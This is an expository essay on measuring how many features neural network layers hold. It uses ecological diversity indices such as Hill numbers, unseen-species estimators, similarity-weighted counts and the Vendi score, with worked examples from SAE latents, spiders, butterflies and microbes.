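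Goel and colleagues applied these entropies to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them. They used entropy to choose three layers of the large model whose activations the small model receives. The large model then accepted 1.6% to 2.2% more drafted tokens than with a standard choice of three layers. This supports order 1 as a useful guide for choosing layers, but they did not test whether order 2 would choose better ones.

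In Pythia-70M, the feature count peaks in the feed-forward layer MLP 1, which fits the claim that early layers hold the most features. Bereska and colleagues find the most features in feed-forward layers, fewer in the residual stream and the fewest in attention. These are all order-1 counts of latents. The earlier power-law estimate for MLP 1, based on 5,600 effective features, gave about 480 at order 2. A later layer with 3,000 equally active latents would have fewer features than MLP 1 at order 1 but more at order 2.

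Counting variance directions can give the opposite impression of early layers from the Pythia result, at either order. In a model with 4,096-dimensional vectors, *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports that three directions hold over 90% of the variance in layers 0 to 4, while later layers spread it over more directions. For a layer that concentrated, the count is at most 8.6 at order 1 and 3.7 at order 2. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies count different things in different networks.

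Results for the last layer conflict even at the same order. Oskin's models have an order-2 count of 70 or more there, but *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports 1.4 for GPT-2 small and 1.17 for GPT-2 medium. Oskin's models have nearly the same design as GPT-2 small, but he trained them himself and removed some of the parameters. The available figures don't show which of these differences explains the gap in counts.

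GPT-2 small needs more than one or two directions, despite its low count. Keeping only the 32 strongest directions raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269, and *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* concludes that the model's function depends on hundreds of weak directions. Changing to order 1 would not reveal them, because a layer with 768 directions and an order-2 count of 1.4 can have an order-1 count of at most 4.3.

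Oskin found that a count can also change without visibly affecting performance. He trained models so that every layer pointed towards the final prediction. This reduced the order-2 count in the earlier layers from about 25 to 14, while perplexity and two language benchmarks stayed within their usual range.

### Two orders for the same layers

*CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives two measures for every layer of GPT-2. Both are based on an estimate of the matrix that best converts a layer's input vectors into its output vectors, so they describe what the layer does to the vectors rather than the vectors themselves. One measure is the entropy of the matrix's unsquared singular values. The other, which the paper calls effective rank, is the number of singular values above a set fraction of the largest.

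An order-0 count needs a cutoff below which singular values are treated as zero, because calculated values are rarely exactly zero. Fu and colleagues tried eight cutoffs from 0.00000001 to 0.1. Layer 3 had a rank of 507 at the lowest cutoff and 64 at the highest, while layers 0 and 1 stayed near 763. The evidence for compression is robust because layer 3 had the lower rank at every cutoff, but the amount of compression depends heavily on the cutoff. The early layers' rank was 1.5 times layer 3's at the lowest cutoff and 12 times layer 3's at the highest.

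The main results also allow a comparison with order 1, if we take the exponential of the published entropies:

| Layer | Singular values above the cutoff | Order-1 count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 683 | 503 |
| 1 | 740 | 645 |
| 2 | 728 | 665 |
| 3 | 323 | 321 |
| 8 | 540 | 528 |
| 9 | 628 | 614 |
| 10 | 711 | 685 |
| 11 | 756 | 713 |

Among GPT-2's 12 layers, five of the 66 pairs change ranking between the thresholded count and order 1, and each of the five includes layer 0, 1 or 2. For example, layer 0 ranks above layers 8 and 9 by the thresholded count but below both at order 1. Layer 3 is lowest by both measures. In this network, the conclusion that middle layers compress holds under both measures, but whether an early layer keeps more directions than a late one can depend on which is used.

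The exact figures should be read with some caution because the average rank at the default cutoff is 392 in the cutoff test but 561 in the main results. The cutoff test used 500 text samples and the main experiment used 2,000 sequences, which may explain part of the difference.

The middle dip also largely disappeared when Fu and colleagues replaced the activation vectors with random nonlinear features computed from them. But the rank depended strongly on how many random features they chose, rising from 49 with 50 features to 4,725 with 10,000. The number of random features can determine much of an order-0 count, as can the size of an SAE dictionary.

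In *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I*, Kapil and Upla (2026) calculated the order-1 and order-2 counts throughout a 12-block image model. They also calculated the share of the strongest direction, which determines the order-infinity count. Deeper layers generally had higher order-1 counts and a smaller share in the strongest direction, so the counts at orders 1 and infinity both tended to rise with depth. The ranking of individual layers could still change with the order, particularly among the last few, whose curves were almost identical.

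In *NerVE*, which also covers both orders, Jha and Reagen report that the choice of optimizer changes how capacity is distributed across depth.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) uses the covariance between token positions to calculate the order-1 count and the strongest direction's share of the variance at each sampled layer. It defines a network's bottleneck as the layer with the lowest order-1 count. If layers X and Y belonged to the same network, Y would be the bottleneck under this definition, even though one direction in X has 70% of the variance.

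## Rare features and the size of the sample

The counts in the preceding sections come from samples of text or images, and a sample can miss rare features. If a latent fires on each token independently with probability *r*, a sample of *m* tokens misses it with probability (1 − *r*)^*m*. For a latent that fires on one token in a million, that probability is 37% with a million tokens and 5% with three million. The order-0 count therefore keeps rising with more text until every latent that can fire has fired.

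This effect can reverse a comparison on its own. The earlier network A with a rare tail had 110 features, but ten of them had almost all the activity. Network B had 61. If we treat the shares as shares of firings and draw firings at random, the expected counts are:

| Firings drawn | A with a rare tail, order 0 | B, order 0 | A with a rare tail, order 2 | B, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.1 | **39.0** | **9.2** | 5.7 |
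| 1,000 | 11.0 | **61.0** | **9.9** | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 19.5 | **61.0** | **10.0** | 6.0 |
| 100,000 | **73.2** | 61.0 | **10.0** | 6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | **110.0** | 61.0 | **10.0** | 6.0 |

At order 0, B seems to have more features until the sample reaches about 71,000 firings. At order 2, A has the higher count from the start, and neither count changes much after the first thousand firings.

The order-2 count settles early because its error depends only on the sample size and the count itself. If *D* is the true count and *m* the number of firings, the expected count in the sample is given by

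1/*D*(*m*) = 1/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*)/*D*

The error is small once *m* is much larger than *D*. For the order-0 count, *m* has to be much larger than 1 divided by the smallest share.

Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014) write in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* that the bias becomes less severe as the order rises. This holds for lists with a long tail, but not for every list. If 1,000 features are equally active, a sample of 1,000 firings gives about 632 at order 0, 564 at order 1 and 500 at order 2. The true profile is flat and the sampled profile can't rise with the order, so the bias must be at least as large at order 2 as at order 0. A more general advantage of order 2 is that we can correct its bias without knowing anything about the features we missed.

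### Equal samples and equal coverage

Ecologists often compare samples of different sizes by rarefaction, which means reducing the larger sample to the size of the smaller one. There is no need to discard individuals at random many times, because the average result has a formula. If a species has *X* of the *n* individuals in a sample, a random subsample of *m* individuals misses it with probability

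C(*n* − *X*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* individuals from *n*. Subtracting this probability from 1 and adding up the results for all species gives the expected order-0 count. For other orders, Chao and colleagues calculate how many species should appear once, twice and so on in the subsample, and put those numbers into Hill's formula.

They illustrate this with spiders from a forest in Massachusetts. Hemlock trees had been logged in some plots, while in others researchers had girdled them, cutting through the bark and leaving them to die.

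| Sample | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girdled, 168 spiders | 26 | 12.1 | **7.8** |
| Logged, 252 spiders | **37** | **14.4** | 6.8 |
| Logged, rarefied to 168 spiders | 31.7 | 13.8 | 6.7 |

Rarefaction cuts the logged plots' lead at order 0 from 11 species to fewer than 6. The reversal between orders 1 and 2 remains, so the difference in sample size did not cause it. However, the confidence intervals overlap at both orders, so the reversal might be due to chance.

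Equal sample sizes can still understate the difference between two networks. Suppose one network has 10 equally active features and another has 20. After ten firings from each, we expect to see 6.5 features in the first and 8.0 in the second, a ratio of 1.2 instead of 2. The ten firings cover 65% of the first network's activity but only 40% of the second's. Covering 65% of the second network's activity takes 20 or 21 firings, after which we expect to have seen 13 features, and the ratio is 2.

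Coverage is the combined share of the species that have appeared in the sample. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate it without knowing what the sample missed. If *p* is a species' share of the population and *n* is the sample size, the probability that the next individual belongs to an unseen species is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* over all species. The expected number of species seen exactly once, written *f*₁, is the sum of *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). For rare species, the second sum is almost exactly *n* times the first, so the unseen share is about *f*₁/*n* and the coverage is about 1 − *f*₁/*n*.

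The girdled sample has 12 species represented by a single spider each and the logged sample has 14, so their coverages are 1 − 12/168 = 93% and 1 − 14/252 = 94%. Reducing the logged sample to 168 spiders also lowers its coverage to about 93%, so here comparing at equal size is the same as comparing at equal coverage. The reversal shrinks at lower coverage, and below 70% the two treatments have almost the same order-2 count.

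### A lower bound on the unseen

Rarefaction makes samples comparable by discarding data. The statistician Anne Chao instead used the rarest observed species to estimate how many are missing. If *f*₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice, her estimate of the total is

observed count + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

To derive it, let *a* = *np* be the number of individuals of a species that we expect in the sample. If *p* is small, the probabilities of seeing the species zero, one and two times are e^(−*a*), *a*e^(−*a*) and *a*²e^(−*a*)/2. Adding these up over all species gives the expected values of *f*₀, *f*₁ and *f*₂, where *f*₀ is the number of unseen species. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that

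(sum of *a*e^(−*a*))² ≤ (sum of e^(−*a*)) × (sum of *a*²e^(−*a*))

In expected counts, this is *f*₁² ≤ *f*₀ × 2*f*₂, so *f*₀ is at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). The two sides are equal if all the species are equally rare. Network A's tail is close to this case. After 100,000 firings, we expect to have seen 36.8 of its 100 rare features once and 18.4 twice. The formula gives 36.8² / (2 × 18.4) = 36.8 unseen features, which is correct.

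Both spider samples have four species with two spiders each. The estimate for the girdled plots is 26 + 12²/8 = 44 species, and for the logged plots it is 37 + 14²/8 = 61.5. Chao and colleagues also give estimators for orders 1 and 2. At order 2, the estimator is *n*(*n* − 1) divided by the sum of *X*(*X* − 1), which leaves out the pairs that match only because they consist of one spider and itself. Applied to the published spider counts, the three estimators give:

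| Order | Girdled, observed | Girdled, estimated | Logged, observed | Logged, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | at least 44 | 37 | at least 61.5 |
| 1 | 12.1 | 13.8 | 14.4 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The corrections are more than 65% at order 0, about 14% at order 1 and less than 5% at order 2.

The true number of species can be far above the lower bound. In *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice*, Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues (2013) constructed communities of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 species that all fitted a Brazilian soil sample of 26,079 bacteria from 2,880 species equally well. The communities differed only in how many species shared the rarest 0.5% of individuals.

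The chain rule shows why this hardly affects order 1. If equally rare species share 0.5% of the individuals, multiplying their number by 100 multiplies the order-1 count by 100^0.005, an increase of 2.3%. The effect at order 2 is negligible. Haegeman and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest counts consistent with a sample, and found that these coincide at order 2, stay close together down to order 1 and diverge below order 1. They found the same pattern in nine samples from soil and seawater, and recommend orders 1 and 2 for comparing microbial communities.

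The order-1 count still requires good coverage, though. Unseen species made up an estimated 0.1% to 5% of total abundance in the samples. At 5%, a hundredfold increase in the number of unseen species would raise the order-1 count by 26%, enough to reverse a close comparison.

Rankings at order 0 can be as unreliable as the counts. In a simulation by Haegeman and colleagues, one community had a twentieth as many species as another, but Chao's formula estimated that it had almost ten times as many. The community with fewer species had more moderately common ones, while the other had a huge number of species too rare to appear in the sample. The estimated ranking at order 0 was therefore the same as the true ranking at orders 1 and 2, which hid a real reversal. A small sample can also create a false reversal.

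Researchers can get more precise estimates at order 0 by assuming a particular shape for the tail of rare species. Haegeman and colleagues object that the sample contains little information about that shape, so the precision comes from the assumption.

### From spiders to latents

Nobody seems to have published an application of unseen-species estimators to SAE latents yet. The closest example is *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which groups a language model's answers to one question by meaning and uses these estimators to estimate how many meanings have not appeared yet. If the meanings follow a simple power law, ten answers can be expected to miss at least one meaning if there are more than four. The same methods could work for latents, with some changes.

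One change is to count each feature's firings instead of summing its activation. Chao's formula uses the number of items that appeared exactly once and the number that appeared exactly twice. Summed activation has no equivalent of these counts because it mixes how often a feature fires with how strongly.

The choice of sampling unit also matters, because the formulas above assume independent draws and tokens from the same document are related. Consider a latent for the name of an obscure politician that fires 50 times in one document out of 50,000 and never in the others. If each document has 1,000 tokens, the latent fires on one token in a million. A sample of a million tokens would miss it 37% of the time if its firings were independent, but 98% of the time if the sample consists of 1,000 whole documents. When the sample does include the right document, the latent fires 50 times and doesn't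 look rare. Counting tokens therefore makes *f*₁ too small and the estimated coverage too high.

Ecologists have the same problem with traps and plots, where individuals arrive in clusters. Chao and colleagues handle it by recording only which species occur in each trap or plot. For latents, we can record which ones fire in each document, and replace *f*₁ and *f*₂ with the numbers of latents that fire in exactly one and exactly two documents. This also allows several latents to fire on the same input. *STADS* (2018), which applies ecological estimators to software testing, uses this version because one test input can belong to several "species". It notes that the estimate is unbiased, rather than just a lower bound, if unseen species and those seen once are about equally easy to detect.

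*A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) adapts Turing and Good's method to observations that can each have several features. Its estimate of how many new features the next observation will add has the same form as *f*₁/*n*. If 200 latents have each fired in only one of 1,000 documents, the next document should add about 0.2 new latents. Researchers can use this estimate to decide whether to process more text.

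However, counting documents changes the shares, because a latent that fires on every token of a document gets the same weight from that document as one that fires once. The counts at orders 1 and 2 therefore change too.

The dictionary size sets an upper limit on the number of active latents, whereas the number of species in a forest has no such known limit. In the layer of Pythia-70M for which Bereska and colleagues report 21,000 active latents, the dictionary has 32,768, so at most about 11,800 can be missing from the sample. They found that the order-1 count levelled off after about 20,000 text samples, but this doesn't show that the number of active latents had also levelled off. Even once that number levels off, the network may have features for which the dictionary has no latent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes the true number of features as unknown and probably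 very large, and proves that under certain conditions a smaller dictionary recovers some of them. More text can reveal latents that haven't yet fired, including some that *SynthSAEBench* would count as dead because they never fired on its evaluation data, but features without a latent can be found only with a larger dictionary.

False rare items can also inflate the estimate. In microbial surveys, errors in reading DNA add nonexistent species to the count, and *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* points out that many of them appear exactly once. Chao's formula squares the number of species that appear once. If six of the 12 species with a single spider in the girdled plots were misidentified members of other species, the estimate would fall from 44 to about 24.5. For latents, activations barely above zero could have a similar effect.

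Discarding rare latents doesn't help estimate how many there are. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark of texts that activate chosen latents, leaves out latents that fire on less than 0.001% of the data, because they might never activate. This cutoff was reasonable for choosing its 205 test cases, but on a million tokens it removes every latent with fewer than ten firings, including all those that Chao's formula needs.

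### Too few inputs for the directions

Counts of variance directions have a stricter limit. With *P* inputs, the covariance matrix has at most *P* − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, because the *P* activation vectors sum to zero after centring and so span at most *P* − 1 dimensions. If we measure a layer with 4,096 neurons on 500 tokens, its count can't exceed 499 at order 0 or any higher order.

Comparing prompts of different lengths can therefore be misleading. In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between prompt length and the rank of a language model's activations. They were looking for signs that the model lacked the knowledge to answer a question, and used only questions it got wrong even with extra documents in the prompt. When they divided the rank of the gradient (the change in weights that would reduce the model's error) by the rank of the activations,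 the correlation with length fell to 0.18.

The participation ratio, or order-2 count, is also too low in small samples. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives an approximate formula for the bias. If *D* is the true count and researchers record *Q* neurons out of a much larger population, then on average

1/measured count ≈ 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/*D*

Researchers can usually record every neuron in a layer of an artificial network, so the 1/*Q* term disappears. The remaining formula is almost the same as the order-2 formula for firings, with inputs in place of firings. The bias matters more here because a layer can have hundreds of directions, and researchers may have only hundreds of inputs.

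This bias shrinks the gap between the counts of two networks measured on the same number of inputs, but does not reverse their order. The order can reverse when the numbers of inputs differ. For example, a layer with a true count of 100 has a measured count of about 91 on 1,000 inputs, while a layer with a true count of 150 has a measured count of about 86 on 200 inputs. The formula requires the activation vectors to have similar lengths, so it doesn't apply to layers with massive activations.

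The paper's correction works like the one for spiders. We can calculate the participation ratio by averaging the squared similarities between pairs of inputs. The usual calculation also pairs each input with itself, which makes the inputs look more alike than they are. The corrected version uses only pairs of different inputs and, if necessary, different neurons. In a simulation with 50 true dimensions, it gave estimates close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

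The researchers also tested the correction on Llama 3, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They took only the last token of each sentence, which avoids sampling related tokens from the same text. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected count was much too low in every layer, but it still rose towards the middle layers and fell afterwards. The corrected count showed finer differences between layers that the uncorrected count had hidden.

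This correction is for order 2. According to the paper, the same approach can estimate sums of higher powers of the eigenvalues, which would cover orders 3, 4 and so on. The approach does not cover the soft rank, because entropy isn't a sum of whole-number powers. A researcher who corrects only the hard rank could get a value above the soft rank, which is impossible for the true counts.

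## Split and near-duplicate features

A larger sample shows which latents are active, but not whether several of them represent the same feature. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger dictionary had separate latents for its letters, its digits and encoded ASCII characters. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation latent that splits into latents for question marks, periods and commas, leaving none for punctuation in general. In a related problem, absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't activate in some of the cases that a narrower latent covers.

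Sparsity encourages splitting. Suppose a question mark's activation vector is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for punctuation and one for question marks. Two latents, one for each direction, need a total activation of 2 to reconstruct it. A single latent along the sum needs only √2, or about 1.41, so it incurs a smaller penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that training recovers features reliably if switching one off does not change the range of values the others can take. Punctuation and question marks do not meet this condition, because a text without punctuation has no question marks.

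Ecologists have a similar problem with species. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, consider a community with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in which taxonomists split the most common species into two equally common ones. The order-infinity count doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, although no animal or plant has changed. For microbes, it is often unclear what counts as a species.

### No order is safe

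Because of the doubling property, networks would keep their ranking if all their features split into two equal parts. Usually, though, only some features split. Network B, with one feature at 0.4 and 60 at 0.01, shows the effect:

| Version of B | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61 | 22.9 | 6.0 |
| Dominant feature split into four | 64 | 39.8 | **21.7** |
| Each rare feature split in two | **121** | 34.7 | 6.1 |

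Splitting a feature with share *p* into *k* equal parts adds *k* − 1 to the order-0 count and multiplies the order-1 count by *k*^*p*. At order 2, the feature's contribution to the sum of squared shares falls from *p*² to *p*²/*k*. Splitting the dominant feature, which has a share of 0.4, into four parts reduces its contribution from 0.16 to 0.04 and more than triples the order-2 count.

High-order counts are stable only when rare features split. The order-0 count hardly changes when one dominant feature splits, but it doubles when all the rare ones do. The order-1 count rises by more than half in both cases.

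Splitting can also remove a reversal in the ranking of two networks. Network A, which has ten equal features, has a lower count than the original network B at order 1 but a higher count at order 2. After B's dominant feature splits into four, B has the higher count at both orders.

### How far latents split

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compares SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. Across that range, the number of active latents per token rose only from 35 to 44, so the average latent fired on 4.6% of tokens in the smallest dictionary and 0.04% in the largest.

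Narrower latents are not proof of splitting, since a larger dictionary also finds new features. To separate the two, the researchers added latents from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768, one at a time. A latent that reduced the reconstruction error contributed something new, while one that increased it mostly repeated what was already there. A decoder cosine of 0.7 separated the two groups fairly well. (The decoder cosine is the cosine of the angle between two latents' dictionary directions: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.)

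By this cutoff, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were new. The other 879 resembled at least one of the 768 old latents, so splitting was modest in this first doubling. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives a lower figure for new latents after a doubling, about one third. Even between dictionaries of equal size, 6% of latents had no counterpart at this cutoff.

How much splitting changes a feature count depends on which latents split. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* looked for pairs of latents in the same dictionary with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the quarter of latents with the largest average share of activation had 1.64 times as many of these near-duplicates per latent as active latents overall. Near-duplicates are therefore more common among the latents whose splitting can raise an order-2 count the most.

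Rare latents are also unreliable because they match poorly between training runs. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They matched each pair of dictionaries by assigning the squared activation of one to similar latents in the other. Across three language models and two dictionary sizes, the weakest latents, which held about 10% of the squared activation, accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch. The strongest, which held about 50%, accounted for 16% to 29%. Raising the diversity order reduces the influence of these rare latents but increases the influence of near-duplicates among the dominant ones.

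### Counts that allow for similarity

Leinster and Cobbold's solution is to include similarity in the count. They put the similarities between species in a matrix **Z**, whose entry *Z*ᵢⱼ runs from 0 for species with nothing in common to 1 for identical species. Each species then has an "ordinariness", the average similarity between it and a randomly chosen individual:

(*Zp*)ᵢ = *Z*ᵢ₁*p*₁ + *Z*ᵢ₂*p*₂ + *Z*ᵢ₃*p*₃ + …

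The count of order *q* is

(*p*₁(*Zp*)₁^(q−1) + *p*₂(*Zp*)₂^(q−1) + …)^(1/(1−q))

with a limit at order 1, as before. If different species have no similarity, (*Zp*)ᵢ is simply *p*ᵢ and the formula becomes Hill's. At order 2, the count is 1 divided by the average similarity of two randomly chosen individuals.

Identical copies of a species count as one species at every order. If a species with share *p* splits into copies that are identical to one another and as similar to every other species as the original was, each copy has the same ordinariness as the original. The copies' shares add up to *p*, so their terms add up to the original term.

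We can apply this to B after its dominant feature has split into four parts with a share of 0.1 each. If any two parts have similarity *s* and all other similarities are zero, each part has an ordinariness of 0.1 + 0.3*s*. The counts are:

| Similarity of the parts | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 39.8 | 21.7 |
| 0.5 | 61.6 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.1 | 23.6 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 61 | 22.9 | 6.0 |

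A similarity of 1 restores all three original counts, and 0.9 comes close.

Similarity can also change which of two real communities is more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold use a survey of butterflies from the canopy and the understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. For the subfamily Charaxinae, they set the similarity of two species to 0.5 if they belong to the same genus and to 0 otherwise. The published numbers of butterflies give these counts:

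| Order | Canopy, no similarity | Understorey, no similarity | Canopy, with similarity | Understorey, with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **6** | 5 | **4.40** | 3.35 |
| 1 | **4.67** | 3.79 | 3.05 | 3.04 |
| 2 | **3.68** | 3.21 | 2.43 | **2.84** |

The canopy is more diverse than the understorey at all three orders when similarity is ignored. Including similarity leaves the canopy more diverse at order 0 but makes the understorey more diverse at order 2, because 72% of the canopy butterflies belong to a single genus, compared with 41% in the understorey.

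Accounting for similarity can also remove a crossing between diversity profiles. Leinster and Cobbold compared gut microbes from a lean child and an overweight mother. The two profiles crossed near order 1 when the calculation ignored similarity, but when it included genetic similarity, the child's count was higher at every order. The margin was tiny, however, since all the counts were then below 1.3.

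### The Vendi score

Machine learning researchers often use another similarity-based count, the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022). The calculation starts with a matrix of similarities between *n* items, such as images, and divides every entry by *n*. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix add to 1, so we can treat them as shares. The original score is the order-1 count of these shares.

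Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extend the Vendi Score to other orders by putting the eigenvalues into Hill's formula. They prove that if a collection consists of identical copies of completely dissimilar items, the nonzero eigenvalues are the items' shares. For example, if a collection has three copies of one image and one copy of a completely dissimilar image, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the scores equal the ordinary effective numbers for shares of 0.75 and 0.25.

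Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generated images, because these orders are sensitive to rare kinds of image. To detect duplicates, they recommend order infinity, where a large group of near-copies raises the largest eigenvalue and so lowers the score.

Latents have unequal shares, so we use the weighted matrix that *Vendi Information Gain* (2025) describes. We multiply each similarity by √(*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ) instead of dividing it by *n*. If the four parts in the split version of B have a pairwise similarity of 0.9, their eigenvalues are 0.37, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

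| Similarity of the parts | Vendi, order 0 | Vendi, order 1 | Vendi, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 35.1 | 13.2 |
| 0.9 | 64 | 26.3 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 61 | 22.9 | 6.0 |

At order 0, the Vendi score merges only exact copies, so it counts near-duplicates as separate features. At order 2, it equals the Leinster–Cobbold count with every similarity squared, because the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the terms *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*Z*ᵢⱼ². Squaring makes moderate similarities matter less. With a similarity of 0.5, the split B has a Vendi score of 13.2 and a Leinster–Cobbold count of 9.4. Network A has 10 by both measures if its features have nothing in common. The two methods can therefore rank A and B differently even when they use the same order and the same similarities.

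### Choosing similarities for latents

One obvious measure of similarity between two latents is the cosine between their decoder vectors, which takes little compute and compares what each latent adds to the reconstruction. Another is co-activation, which measures how consistently the two latents are active together. Suvorikova and colleagues define it as the average product of the two activations, divided by the square root of the product of their average squares. A third measure compares the latents' effects on the network's output.

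These choices can give opposite results. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can point in the same direction and never fire together, or point at right angles and always fire in proportion. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a real pair in Pythia-160M that comes close to the first case. One latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Adding equal amounts of either direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active changed the output in almost the same way.

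If two latents are equally active and have similarity *s*, their Leinster–Cobbold count is 2/(1 + *s*) at every order. The pair's three measured similarities would give:

| Basis of similarity | Similarity | Count if equally active |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | 0.74 | 1.15 |
| Firings in common, as a fraction of tokens where either fires | 0.02 | 1.96 |
| Cosine between effects of adding each direction | 0.94 | 1.03 |

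The similarity between two latents also depends on how their effects are measured. Suvorikova and colleagues remove each latent's contribution from the same inputs and compare the changes in output. If the output responds linearly, the similarity is the latents' co-activation multiplied by the cosine between their directions' effects. Two latents that never fire together therefore have a similarity of zero, even if adding either one would have the same effect.

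This is a serious drawback for split features. Separate latents for question marks and commas rarely fire on the same token, so neither co-activation nor the removal test would merge them. The decoder cosine, or the effect of adding each direction, is a better test for merging. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, decoder cosine and co-activation agree closely when the cosine is above 0.5 (*R*² = 0.87), but that comparison is between latents from different dictionaries. Two dictionaries can each have a latent for the same feature, and these will fire together. Within one dictionary, sparsity makes such duplication less likely.

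Decoder cosines can be negative, but Leinster and Cobbold's similarities cannot. In the earlier example of two features in one neuron, the two latents point in opposite directions. Taking the absolute value would merge them, although they represent different features. Replacing negative cosines with zero would keep them separate, but it would also separate opposite latents that represent a single property.

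Small overlaps also add up. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035. If latents have that average similarity, the order-2 count can't exceed about 28, however many latents there are. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that the Vendi score equals the number of items only when all of them are completely dissimilar. A Vendi score based on cosines can't exceed 512 here at any order, which is also the ceiling for a count of variance directions.

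We can avoid this ceiling in Leinster and Cobbold's count by setting all cosines below some cutoff to zero, but the right cutoff varies between models. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* uses 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, based on which latents improved the reconstruction. With these cutoffs, a pair of latents with a cosine of 0.5 would count as similar in Gemma 2 2B but unrelated in GPT-2.

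Adjusting for similarity does not undo every change that a larger dictionary makes. Suppose a small dictionary has latents for three colours and three shapes, while a larger one has a latent for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square". If all are equally active and the original six directions are at right angles, the small dictionary's count is 6. In the larger one, each latent has a cosine of 0.5 with the four others that share its colour or shape. Its Leinster–Cobbold count is 3 at every order, or 9 if we ignore similarity, so neither figure matches the original six features.

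### Has the arbitrary choice only moved?

One can object that this replaces an arbitrary order with an arbitrary similarity matrix. Leinster and Cobbold anticipate this objection and reply that diversity does depend on which characteristics matter to us. One community can be more diverse than another genetically but less diverse functionally. They add that ignoring similarity is also a choice, and an extreme one, because it assumes that different species have nothing in common.

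The reply is a convincing defence of using similarities, but it does not make the result depend less on our choices. We still have to choose an order, as the butterflies show, and a similarity matrix for thousands of latents involves far more choices than a single number. However, we can test some of the matrix's entries. If two latents have a high similarity because they supposedly do the same job, adding either direction should change the network's output in the same way. No comparable experiment can show that order 1 is right and order 2 is wrong.

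Researchers can also check whether a conclusion holds at different similarity values. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does this for another measure, the agreement between dictionaries from separate training runs, by removing duplicates at cosine cutoffs from 0.6 to 0.9. It finds that duplicates can inflate the measured agreement. For networks A and B, Leinster and Cobbold's count at order 2 switches from ranking the split B higher to ranking A higher when the similarity of B's four parts rises above 0.45. With the Vendi score, the ranking switches at 0.67.

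## Dividing feature diversity within and between networks

Once we have matched the latents of two networks, we can count the features that the networks have between them and work out how many they share. Ecologists do this with species at several sites, using three terms from the ecologist Robert Whittaker. Alpha diversity is the diversity within a typical site, gamma diversity is the diversity of all sites pooled, and beta diversity is the difference between sites. Whittaker related them by multiplication:

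gamma = alpha × beta

To apply this to networks, we give each matched feature a share in each network, with zero where the network lacks the feature. If the networks have equal weight, a feature's pooled share is the average of its shares. Gamma is the effective number of features in the pooled list. Beta is the effective number of completely distinct networks. For two networks, it runs from 1, when their shares are identical, to 2, when they have no features in common.

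Calculating alpha by averaging the networks' counts can give a result above gamma. Suppose one network has a single feature, and another has 100 equally active features, including that one. At order 2 their counts are 1 and 100, which average 50.5, but the pooled count is only 3.9, because the shared feature has just over half of the pooled activity. *Entropy and Diversity* avoids this by averaging before converting to an effective number. Here the sums of squared shares are 1 and 0.01, which average 0.505, so alpha is 1/0.505, or 1.98, and beta is 1.96.

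At order 1, the same procedure averages the networks' entropies and takes the exponential. By the chain rule, the entropy of the pool is the average entropy within networks plus a term for the differences between them. Taking the exponential of both sides turns this sum into Whittaker's product, in which the effective number within networks times the effective number between them equals the effective number for the pool.

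### Adding or multiplying

Other ecologists preferred to add. Lande (1996), in *Statistics and partitioning of species diversity, and similarity among multiple communities*, pointed out that species richness, Shannon entropy and the Gini–Simpson index can never be lower in the pool than on average within communities. Subtracting one from the other therefore always gives a beta of zero or more:

beta = gamma − alpha

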